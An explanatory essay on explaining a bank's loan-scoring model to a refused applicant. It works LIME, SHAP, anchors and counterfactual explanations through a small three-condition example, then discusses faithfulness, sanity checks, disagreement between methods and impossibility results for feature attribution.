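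It is difficult to extend an explanation of one sentence pattern to a whole model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers often cannot tell whether they have found the whole mechanism or one of several that produce the same behaviour. Most current methods for language models trace how the network produced a single token (a word or part of a word). In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved "lens", a tool that lists some of the concepts a language model represents partway through its calculation, but they ask readers to treat the result like a colleague's preliminary experiment.

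Two leading research teams have turned away from complete explanations. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could make measurable progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand networks fully and now concentrates on catching and investigating misbehaviour by AI models. This work is useful, but it is intended for developers.

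*XNNTab* is closer to the applicant's situation because it deals with tabular data. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second model that re-expresses the activity of a network's units as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. On all seven datasets, the resulting model scored within 0.01 of an ordinary neural network. On six of them it scored below XGBoost, in one case by 0.064. So a more readable network can perform about as well as an ordinary one, but these scores do not measure whether a refused applicant would understand its features.

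Very little of this research seems likely to have reached affected people. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that explanations of all kinds, including those from sparse autoencoders, rarely influence how people work. They used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences, and only 11 percent included any study with users.

### Hard to explain now, or impossible to explain

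Calling a neural network unexplainable can mean that nobody has explained it yet or that nobody ever could. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes both cases in its definition of a black box as a model that is "temporarily or persistently" non-interpretable.

Some opacity is temporary. When Cammarata first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the units in its last layer were interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with its size and training data unchanged, Cammarata judged 99 to 100 percent of them interpretable. If that holds up, much of the opacity that seemed to be a basic property of neural networks came from a flaw in InceptionV1.

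Other limits would remain however good the tools became. If the score depends on many combinations of 20 features, no complete account of it will fit in a letter, and a description of the mechanism may be as hard to follow as the network. Rudin points out that a perfect explanation would equal the model, so no short statement can cover every applicant. A short statement can still be true, though. For example, "With debts of 10,000 instead of 12,000, your score would have been 0.91" can be exactly right even if nobody understands the network.

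No progress in interpreting neural networks would justify the decisions made with them. Researchers may one day show precisely how a bank's network makes a recent job change count against applicants with debts, but deciding whether it should count requires a judgment about lending.

A bank that tells an applicant its model is impossible to explain has usually chosen to use that model. The applicant can reasonably ask whether the bank tried a readable model on the same loans, and how much accuracy it would have lost by using it.

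## How the main explanation methods work

LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactual explanations are widely used post-hoc methods. Whoever produces the explanation, usually the bank, runs the model on altered versions of the application and looks at how the score or decision changes. LIME and SHAP produce feature attributions, and anchors are rules that are enough to settle the decision.

The methods are easiest to compare on a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose the bank's model uses only three conditions. A is 1 if the applicant's income is at least 35,000, D is 1 if their debts are below 10,000, and T is 1 if they have been in their job for at least two years. Otherwise each is 0. The score is

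f(A, D, T) = 0.2 + 0.2A + 0.1D + 0.1T + 0.3AD

and the bank lends at 0.5 or more. The last term is a bonus of 0.3 for people who have both a high enough income and low enough debts. Low debts are therefore worth 0.1 to someone on a low income and 0.4 to someone on a high one. The refused applicant, with an income of 30,000, debts of 12,000 and one year in the job, meets none of the conditions and scores 0.2.

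| A (income) | D (debts) | T (time in job) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | refused (the applicant) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | refused |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | refused |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | refused |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | approved |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | approved |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | refused |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | approved |

The table covers every possible applicant, so a reader can check each explanation below against it.

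### LIME: a weighted sum that fits near the applicant

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave roughly like a weighted sum for people who resemble the applicant, and LIME tries to find that sum.

The explainer, meaning the person or organisation that runs the method, first makes many altered copies of the application and gets the model's score for each. LIME gives copies that resemble the original more weight than copies that differ from it a lot. It then fits a weighted sum to the scores, and the weights in that sum are the explanation. In symbols:

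ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−dist(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the application, f is the bank's model, g is a candidate weighted sum, and ξ(x) is the weighted sum LIME returns. Each z is an altered copy of the application, and z′ is the same copy in terms a person can read. For the three conditions, z and z′ are identical, but for a model that processes text, z′ might list which words are present. L adds up the squared differences between the model's scores and the candidate's, each multiplied by the copy's weight πₓ(z). That weight shrinks as the distance between x and z grows, and the width σ controls how fast. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, and "argmin" means the g that makes the whole expression smallest.

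The penalty in the 2016 paper limits an explanation to at most K features. If the bank set K to 1, the applicant would learn only about income.

If the explainer uses all eight rows of the table as copies and weights them equally, the best-fitting sum is 0.125 + 0.35A + 0.25D + 0.10T. If it uses only the application itself and the three copies that differ from it in one condition, the sum is 0.2 + 0.2A + 0.1D + 0.1T. The sums differ because of the bonus for having both a high income and low debts. No single change to the application produces that combination, so the bonus doesn't affect the second sum. When all eight rows are used, the regression adds half the bonus to the coefficient for income and half to the coefficient for debts.

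Between these extremes, the answer depends on σ. If the distance is the ordinary straight-line one, its square is the number of changed conditions. For this model, LIME then gives income a weight of 0.2 + 0.3q and debts a weight of 0.1 + 0.3q, where

q = 1 / (1 + exp(1/σ²))

A width of 1 makes q about 0.27, so income gets 0.28 and debts 0.18. q approaches one half as the width grows and zero as it shrinks, and nothing in the model determines which width is right.

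Neither sum matches the model everywhere. The one fitted to all eight rows is off by 0.075 on every row, including the applicant's, where it gives 0.125 instead of 0.2. The one fitted to single changes is exact for the four cases it used, but it gives someone who meets every condition 0.6 instead of 0.9. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model is highly non-linear even close to the applicant. They suggest estimating the quality of the fit and showing it to the user. This would help the applicant, who can't tell from a weight of 0.35 alone whether the fit is good or bad.

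With a more complicated model, the choice of neighbourhood can change the direction of an effect as well as its size. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, draw a wavy score curve for a single feature and fit straight lines around the same point over different ranges of values. One line rises and another falls. They compare the problem to telling a driver which way is north, which is enough for a short trip but less useful on a longer one, where the road may double back.

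Chance also affects the explanation, because 20 yes-or-no features allow 1,048,576 possible copies and the explainer usually tries only a random selection. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 and needed less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a model made of 1,000 trees. They considered LIME fairly robust to this randomness, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty it creates. An explainer can check how much the results vary by running LIME several times on the same application. If debts rank second in one run and fifth in the next, neither ranking should be presented to the applicant as fact.

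LIME can still reveal that a model relies on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell whether messages came from a discussion group about Christianity or one about atheism, and it correctly classified 94 percent of messages not used in training. For one message, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were from the atheism group. The developers could see from this that they shouldn't trust the accuracy figure. They needed only a rough account of what the model relied on, not exact weights.

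### SHAP: dividing up the gap between two scores

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score.

Take as the reference a person who meets all three conditions and scores 0.9. The applicant scores 0.7 less. To divide up the 0.7, the explainer begins with the reference person and replaces their features with the applicant's, one at a time, noting how far the score falls at each step. If income comes first, the score drops from 0.9 to 0.4. If debts have already changed, changing income lowers the score by only 0.2, because the bonus has gone. SHAP deals with this by averaging over every possible order:

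φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The Shapley value of feature i is φᵢ. F is the set of all features, and M is the number of features in it. S is any set of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the change from the reference person's score when the features in S are switched to the applicant's values while the others keep the reference person's. The second bracket is the change in score from switching feature i after the features in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. The exclamation marks are factorials, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.

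Changing income lowers the score by 0.5 in the half of the orders where it comes before debts, and by 0.2 in the half where it comes after. Its Shapley value is the average, −0.35. Changing debts lowers the score by 0.4 if it comes before income and by 0.1 if it comes after, so the Shapley value of debts is −0.25. Changing time in the job lowers the score by 0.10 in every order, so its value is −0.10. The three values add up to −0.70, the whole gap.

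The bank could instead compare the applicant with someone it only just approved, who has a sufficient income and enough years in the job but debts of 10,000 or more. This reference person, (1, 0, 1), scores 0.5. The Shapley values become −0.2 for income, 0 for debts and −0.1 for time in the job. Debts get 0 because both people have high debts, so debts cannot explain why one got the loan and the other didn't. A value of 0 therefore doesn't show that the model ignores debts.

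*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) recommends reading Shapley values as contrasts of this kind. When the reference is a group, each Shapley value is the average of the values from comparing the applicant with each member. If the reference is all eight rows of the table, weighted equally, the applicant's values are about −0.14, −0.09 and −0.05.

SHAP values depend on the reference, even for a scorecard that anyone can read. Lundberg and Lee show that if a model is a weighted sum and its features are treated as independent, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's figure and the average. The earlier scorecard subtracts one point per 1,000 of debt. If the average debt is 8,000, the SHAP value for the applicant's debt of 12,000 is −4 points. If the average is 15,000, the value is +3, so the same debt counts in the applicant's favour.

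Lundberg and Lee's case for SHAP rests on three properties. The values and the reference score must add up to the applicant's score. A missing feature must get zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are included, its value must not fall. They prove that only Shapley values have all three properties. The proof applies only after somebody has decided what score to use when some of the applicant's features are left out, so it does not establish a single correct attribution, though it is sometimes taken to do so.

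Merrick and Taly use a model that recommends furniture movers to show how much that decision matters. The model approves all men and rejects all women, regardless of lifting ability. For a man who lifts well, SHAP as Lundberg and Lee define it attributes 0.05 to sex and 0.05 to lifting. KernelSHAP, their practical approximation, attributes 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting, while a third method, IME, attributes 0.50 to sex and nothing to lifting.

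The odd result for lifting arises because SHAP's original definition fills in missing features with values typical of people who share the known ones. In the example's data every good lifter is a man, so knowing that somebody lifts well raises the expected score. Someone who saw only these two numbers would think that the model relied on lifting as much as on sex. KernelSHAP avoids this by filling in the missing features without regard to the known ones. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes this version as widely used. However, KernelSHAP can test the model on people who do not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job.

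LIME and SHAP are closer relatives than they look. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if the explainer replaces its distance-based weights with

πₓ(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

where |z′| is the number of features that keep the applicant's values and C(M, |z′|) is the number of ways to choose that many out of M. The weight is infinite when all or none of the features keep the applicant's values, which forces the sum to match the applicant's score and the reference score exactly.

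In the three-condition model, LIME with all eight rows and SHAP with the reference (1, 1, 1) give numbers of the same size: 0.35, 0.25 and 0.10. SHAP's numbers are negative because they measure a shortfall from the reference. The sizes match because the model is simple, and both methods split a bonus for two conditions in half. If the 0.3 bonus required all three conditions, each condition's share of it would be 0.1 in SHAP and 0.075 in LIME.

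Calculating exact Shapley values also requires a score for every set of features, and the bank's 20 features form over a million sets. In practice, programs sample here too, and Merrick and Taly criticise existing methods for not quantifying the uncertainty in the resulting numbers.

### Anchors: rules that settle the decision

A list of weights does not show which other cases it applies to. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) use LIME to explain a model that judges whether a film review is positive. LIME gives "not" a positive weight in a sentence that contains "not bad", and a reader could easily assume, wrongly, that the word counts as positive elsewhere. They propose rules instead, which have clear limits because each rule applies only when its conditions hold.

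Two quantities describe a rule R:

prec(R) = P( d(z) = d(x) given that z satisfies R )

cov(R) = P( z satisfies R )

Here x is the application, z is a case drawn at random from a collection the explainer chooses, d is the model's decision, and P means probability. Coverage is the share of all cases that the rule applies to. Precision is the share of those cases that get the same decision as the applicant. A rule is an anchor if the applicant satisfies it and its precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. Among the anchors they find, they prefer the one with the greatest coverage.

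The search begins with an empty rule that applies to everyone. The bank refuses five of the eight cases in the table, so if all eight are equally likely, the empty rule has a precision of 0.625. The program then tries each of the applicant's features as a condition. The bank refuses three of the four cases with debts of 10,000 or more, and three of the four with less than two years in the job, so both rules have a precision of 0.75. It refuses all four cases with an income below 35,000, so "income below 35,000" is an anchor with a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.5, and the search can stop.

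The bank also refuses everyone with debts of 10,000 or more and less than two years in the job, whatever they earn. This rule is another anchor, also with a precision of 1 but with a coverage of 0.25. An applicant who received only this rule might reasonably conclude that income had nothing to do with the refusal.

For larger models, the program has to estimate precision from samples, and it draws more samples for rules that are hard to tell apart. It accepts a rule when there is a high enough probability (95 percent in the paper) that the rule's precision is at least τ. If no rule passes, it keeps the ten best candidates and adds another condition to each. *MAnchors* (2025), which proposes a faster version, describes this as a gradual move from a general explanation to one specific to the input. Each added condition reduces coverage or leaves it unchanged.

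Software does not always follow the published definition. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), an analysis of anchors for text, the default program looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the greatest coverage, because coverage can take a lot of computation. For the applicant, both approaches select the rule about income as long as all eight rows are equally likely. They select different rules if only 10 percent of the bank's applicants earn less than 35,000, while 30 percent have high debts and a short time in the job. The rule about debts and time in the job then has greater coverage, but the rule about income is still shorter.

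Precision also depends on the collection of cases. If hardly anyone with debts of 10,000 or more has both a high income and two years in the job, the bank might refuse 96 percent of people with such debts. "Debts of 10,000 or more" would then pass the 0.95 test without any change to the model.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried anchors on records from Lending Club, an online lender. For one loan that the model expected to go bad, the anchor was a FICO score, a common American credit score, of 649 or less. For a model made of 400 trees, anchors on this data held for 99.3 percent of the new cases they applied to, and each anchor applied to 28.4 percent of cases on average. On records of people released from prison, each anchor applied to only 4.8 percent of cases on average.

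Anchors work worst near the decision boundary. For one person in an earnings dataset, the model estimated a 0.57 probability of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor needed nine conditions, including country, race, age and occupation. Almost any change would have reversed the prediction, so no short rule could guarantee it. An applicant whom the bank narrowly refuses can therefore expect a long rule that applies to few other people.

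### Counterfactual explanations: the nearest application that succeeds

Wachter and colleagues illustrate counterfactual explanations with a loan applicant who earns £30,000 and would have got the loan with £45,000. To find such statements, they reverse the process that trains a network. The program keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the application until it gets the score the explainer wants:

argmin over x′, max over λ, of [ λ (f(x′) − y′)² + dist(x, x′) ]

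Here x is the real application, x′ is the altered one, f is the model and y′ is the target score. The first term penalizes missing the target, and the second penalizes moving away from the real application. λ sets how much the target matters compared with staying close. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ, and repeats until the score is near enough to the target. It starts from several random points because the search can get stuck. The different results can serve as alternative explanations.

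For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

dist(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where xₖ is the applicant's figure for feature k and x′ₖ the altered one. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is a measure of how much people typically differ on that feature: take everyone's distance from the median, then take the median of those distances. A change of 5,000 in income counts as small if incomes vary widely and large if they do not. This distance also tends to leave most features alone, which keeps the explanation short.

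Because the three conditions are yes-or-no, the explainer can read the table instead of adjusting values gradually. No single change is enough, since the best one, a higher income, raises the score only to 0.4. Two pairs of changes are enough. The applicant would have scored 0.5 with an income of at least 35,000 and two years in the job, and 0.8 with that income and debts below 10,000. The third pair, lower debts and more time in the job, gives only 0.4.

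If distance is the number of changed conditions, the two successful pairs tie. With a target of exactly 0.5, the formula breaks the tie in favour of income with time in the job, because the other pair overshoots the target by 0.3. Günther and colleagues use a definition that requires only the nearest point with a different decision, so it doesn't break the tie.

Counting the actual amounts also breaks the tie. The applicant needs 5,000 more income in either case, plus one more year in the job or a little over 2,000 less debt. Suppose the MAD at one bank is 10,000 for income, 4,000 for debts and four years for time in the job. The distance is then 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 with the extra year and about 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 with the lower debts, so the applicant gets the explanation about time in the job. At another bank, where the MAD is 10,000 for debts and two years for time in the job, the distances are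 1 and about 0.7, and the applicant gets the explanation about debts. The explanations differ only because the banks have different customers, since the applicant and the model are the same.

Wachter and colleagues showed that the choice of distance measure matters, using a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their previous grade average, admission test score and race. They searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With an unweighted squared distance, one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4, and another would have needed a negative grade average. This distance treated a one-point change in grade average the same as a one-point change in test score, although test scores have a much wider range. With the MAD-weighted distance, the grade averages stayed the same and the first student needed a test score of 34.9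 instead of 18.3.

For both black students in the example, the nearest counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that race may still have affected a prediction even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. Similarly, debts affect the loan applicant's score even though one of the two counterfactuals does not mention them.

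Most current tools use search shortcuts that find a close counterfactual but do not guarantee the nearest one, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out. What counts as close is also open to dispute, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh cite an argument that no objective measure of overall similarity exists. Wachter and colleagues call their distance measure a sensible first choice and recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, but they do not require that the applicant be able to make the changes.

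### One refusal and several correct explanations

| Method | Setting | Result for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | all eight cases, equal weight | income 0.35, debts 0.25, time in job 0.10 |
| LIME | single changes only | income 0.2, debts 0.1, time in job 0.1 |
| SHAP | compared with (1, 1, 1) | income −0.35, debts −0.25, time in job −0.10 |
| SHAP | compared with (1, 0, 1) | income −0.2, debts 0, time in job −0.1 |
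| Anchor | all eight cases equally likely | income below 35,000 |
| Counterfactual | fewest changed conditions | higher income with more time in the job, or higher income with lower debts |

Debts come second, tie for second or don't count at all, depending on the method, but every result in the table is correct by its method's definition. A more accurate program would not make the results agree, because each method describes something different. LIME describes how the score varies around the applicant. SHAP breaks down the difference in score between the applicant and someone else. An anchor gives conditions that are enough for a refusal, and a counterfactual gives changes that would have been enough for a loan.

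Applicants who confuse these questions can misjudge what would get them a loan. Income has the largest number in every attribution, and it is the only feature in the anchor. An applicant who sees −0.35 next to income might add 0.35 to their score of 0.2, get 0.55, and conclude that a better-paid job would be enough. But if their income rose to 35,000 and nothing else changed, the model would give 0.4 and the bank would refuse again. The −0.35 includes half of a bonus that this applicant can't get while their debts are high. The anchor doesn't show that a higher income would be enough either, only that a low income is enough for a refusal.

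The explainer therefore has to make several choices that the model does not settle:

- the reference person or group for SHAP, and how to fill in the features left out
- the neighbourhood for LIME, which includes the altered copies and how fast their weight falls with distance
- the collection of cases on which to measure an anchor's precision and coverage, and the precision it must reach
- the distance and the target score for a counterfactual
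- how many features, rules or counterfactuals to show

If the applicant wants to know why they were refused a loan when others got one, people whom the bank narrowly approved are a more sensible reference than an ideal customer. Merrick and Taly likewise argue that the explainer should choose the reference to fit the question. But the bank could also choose a reference group with high debts to avoid discussing how it treats debt, and the resulting numbers would be just as correct. This matters most where a lender must give specific reasons for a refusal, as US credit rules require. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, publishes official interpretations of those rules.

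The bank could deal with much of this by giving the settings along with the result. The applicant cannot tell from "Debts: −0.25" whom the bank compared them with. Without that information, even an adviser with a complete copy of the model could not check the number.

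## Whether an explanation is true of the model

Suppose the refused applicant receives a letter that gives high debts as the main reason. Most people would find this convincing, even if the model ignored debts altogether. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model does.

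One of their examples is a program that learns from explanations people have written and adds similar text to each of a model's decisions. The text will probably sound right, but nothing guarantees that it has any connection with the model. Where an explanation has legal consequences, they argue, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case, since an applicant who gets an absurd reason will at least question it.

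Faithfulness comes in degrees, so it is useful to ask how far, and in what respect, an explanation matches the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that a faithfulness check is worthless unless the explanation could fail it.

Researchers disagree about what makes an explanation faithful to the model. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, count an explanation as faithful if the method achieves its own mathematical objective. By that standard, a correctly calculated attribution is always faithful. But an applicant who sees −0.25 next to "debts" will probably think that paying off debts would raise the score, which a correct calculation doesn't guarantee. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that the common tests of faithfulness measure different things, so the same method can pass one and fail another.

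### Explanations that survive the loss of the model

A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to an image-recognition network's answer. In an influential early test of these maps, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map cannot describe what a network has learned if it stays the same after that learning is destroyed. In one experiment, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. In another, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. This network did no better than guessing on new images.

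Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps no matter how many of the network's layers were randomized. When the network had been trained on shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten 0. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using a network, produced pictures very similar to these maps. Plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, passed both the random-layer and shuffled-label tests.

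Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. A bird was still visible in its map after much of the network had been randomized. But someone judging the map by eye would have missed that the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, lost their relation to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers changed.

These experiments provide little evidence about LIME and SHAP on loan data. Both methods calculate their explanations from the model's scores, so randomizing the model's weights would normally change the explanations. The idea behind the test still applies to any explanation a bank sends out. If the bank replaced its model with a random one and its letters still gave high debts as the reason, the letters would not be explaining the model's decisions. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, since an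 explanation can depend on the model and still misdescribe it.

### Methods that contradict each other

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Most compared the top features, their order and their signs, and ignored differences in the raw numbers, which they did not consider comparable. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the same refusal in another.

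The researchers turned these criteria into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations A and B have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. If two explanations pick the same five features but rank only one of them in the same position, feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 0.2.

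They then compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for a number of defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Feature agreement looked better, partly because the data has only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three. The methods disagreed more on a German dataset with 20 features for 1,000 loan applicants. Disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

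In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. Another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better, which selects for plausibility. Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two used a measure such as faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86 percent had no principled approach, is therefore based on 12 of 14 people.

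A more recent paper on credit risk, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), found a similar pattern. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ranked them quite differently. LIME's top feature, whether the borrower owns their home, was eleventh in SHAP. The paper warns against averaging the two rankings, because this produces a third ranking that neither method supports.

Two explanations can conflict without either being wrong. The applicant's debts had a SHAP value of −0.25 against one reference person and 0 against another, and both values were correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between methods is informative only if they use the same baseline and alter the input in the same way, which in most reported cases they do not. Otherwise the methods calculate different quantities, so there is little reason to expect their results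 to agree.

This answers the criticism that the methods are broken, but it doesn't help an applicant who gets only one result and doesn't know which quantity it measures. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) also reports that, even with the same method, tree-based and linear models that make identical predictions can get systematically different attributions. It found this for both SHAP and LIME. One likely reason is that both methods also run the model on invented people, whom the two models may score differently.

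*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. Data scientists would have fewer conflicting explanations to reconcile, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model if the developer trained for it.

### What a correct attribution leaves open

Even a single, correctly calculated attribution may not answer the applicant's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for a wide class of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A small example contains the main idea. Suppose debt is the only feature, and the bank might be using either of two models. Each model's score follows straight lines between the points in the table:

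| Debt | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 12,000 (the applicant) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 14,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 20,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Suppose the reference group for SHAP is two past borrowers, with debts of 2,000 and 20,000. Their average score is 0.6 in both models. Because each model has only one feature, the SHAP value is the applicant's score minus that average, which is −0.2 in both. But repaying 2,000 would raise the applicant's score to 0.5 in model A and lower it to 0.3 in model B. The applicant cannot tell from the SHAP value whether repaying would raise or lower the score.

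An applicant's SHAP value can also change when the model's outputs near that applicant stay the same. If model A gave the borrower with the small debt 0.3 instead of 0.9, the applicant's SHAP value would change from −0.2 to +0.1.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A complete method's values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference group's average score. When a model is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, a linear method bases each feature's value only on that feature's curve. The theorem also assumes that some members of the reference group fall outside the range of changes that interests the applicant, and that the class of models is flexible enough to take any shape beyond that range, as in the table. Neural networks of moderate size are usually flexible enough.

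Now take any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two hypotheses, such as "repaying raises the score" and "repaying lowers it". Its specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among the models that fit the hypothesis. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

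specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A perfect rule would score 1 on both. Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on both, which reaches the limit.

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a family of simple one-feature curves with randomly chosen coefficients, they proved that the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approvals, and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better, probably because the networks behaved fairly simply for inputs similar to each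 person's.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising because nobody should expect one number per feature to capture a highly irregular model. That is mathematically fair, but many people take a positive attribution to mean that more of the feature gives a higher score, and the theorem shows that this does not hold in general. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves a separate limit for very simple models with correlated features, and shows that attributions to groups of features can avoid it.

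Running the model again with debts of 10,000 would answer the applicant's question more directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such repeated querying and calculate how many runs it takes. Suppose the question is whether a 5 percent change in any of 10 features can move the output by more than 1 percent. If the model's slope has a known limit, about 20,000 runs give a better than 90 percent chance of detecting such an effect, with no false alarms. A bank's computer could do that quickly, but the applicant would need access to the model.

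### When an explanation rules anything out

Günther and colleagues ask, more generally, what the applicant learns about the model from the explanation. Suppose the applicant knows which three conditions the bank's model uses, but not how it uses them. There are eight possible combinations of these conditions, and the applicant knows that their own combination leads to a refusal. Each of the other seven could lead to a loan or a refusal, so 2⁷ = 128 models remain possible.

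If the bank says that it refuses everyone with an income below 35,000, the applicant learns the decision for three more combinations, and 16 models remain. If the bank says instead that someone with a higher income and two years in the job would get the loan, 64 models remain. If it adds that no single change would have been enough, the applicant learns the decision for three further combinations, and 8 models remain.

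With exact amounts in place of yes-or-no conditions, the number of possible models is infinite, so the definition compares what the models can predict for a sample of people. Let F be the class of models the applicant considers possible. F_predict contains those that give the applicant's actual score, and F_explain contains those for which the explanation would also be correct. The explanation is informative if

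P( F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S ) > 0

S is a random sample of people, and "|S" restricts each model to its predictions for them. The symbol ⊊ means "is contained in, but smaller than". The condition requires a nonzero chance that the explanation rules out at least one previously possible set of predictions for the sample. An explanation that only repeats the applicant's score is perfectly faithful but doesn't rule out any of these sets.

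The proof that many explanations fail this test works by altering a model only very close to the person who received the explanation. Suppose the bank tells the applicant the slope of the score, meaning how it responds to tiny changes in each feature. Let g be any model that gives the applicant the right score but has a different slope at that point. If the features are exact amounts, 1,000 other people drawn at random will all differ at least slightly from the applicant, which leaves a small gap around the applicant with nobody else in it. Within that gap, g can be altered to have the stated slope. The altered model fits the explanation and gives all 1,000 people the same scores as before. Since g could have given them any scores, the explanation doesn't rule out any scores for them.

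SHAP needs a different alteration because its values also depend on the scores of people very different from the applicant. However, apart from the overall average, they depend only on the scores of people, real or invented, who share at least one exact figure with the applicant. Since none of the 1,000 random people do, a decision tree of unlimited depth can put each of them in a separate tiny region and give them any score without changing the applicant's SHAP values.

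The results depend on both the method and the class of models:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Slope (gradient) | all smooth models, even with a limit on how steep they are | smooth models with limits on both the slope and how fast it changes |
| SHAP | trees of any depth, and additive models whose curves are such trees | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
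| Perfect anchor (no exceptions) | – | trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest ("weak") | trees of any depth, all continuous models | trees of limited depth; models with limited slope, if the bank also gives the counterfactual's score |
| Guaranteed nearest counterfactual ("strong") | – | trees of any depth, all continuous models |

Perfect anchors and strong counterfactuals do well because each establishes what the model decides for a whole region of inputs. A perfect anchor has no exceptions, so everyone who satisfies it gets the same decision. A strong counterfactual is the nearest case with a different decision, so everyone closer to the applicant gets the same decision as the applicant. An anchor with a precision of 0.95 loses this advantage, since any particular person who satisfies it could be one of the exceptions.

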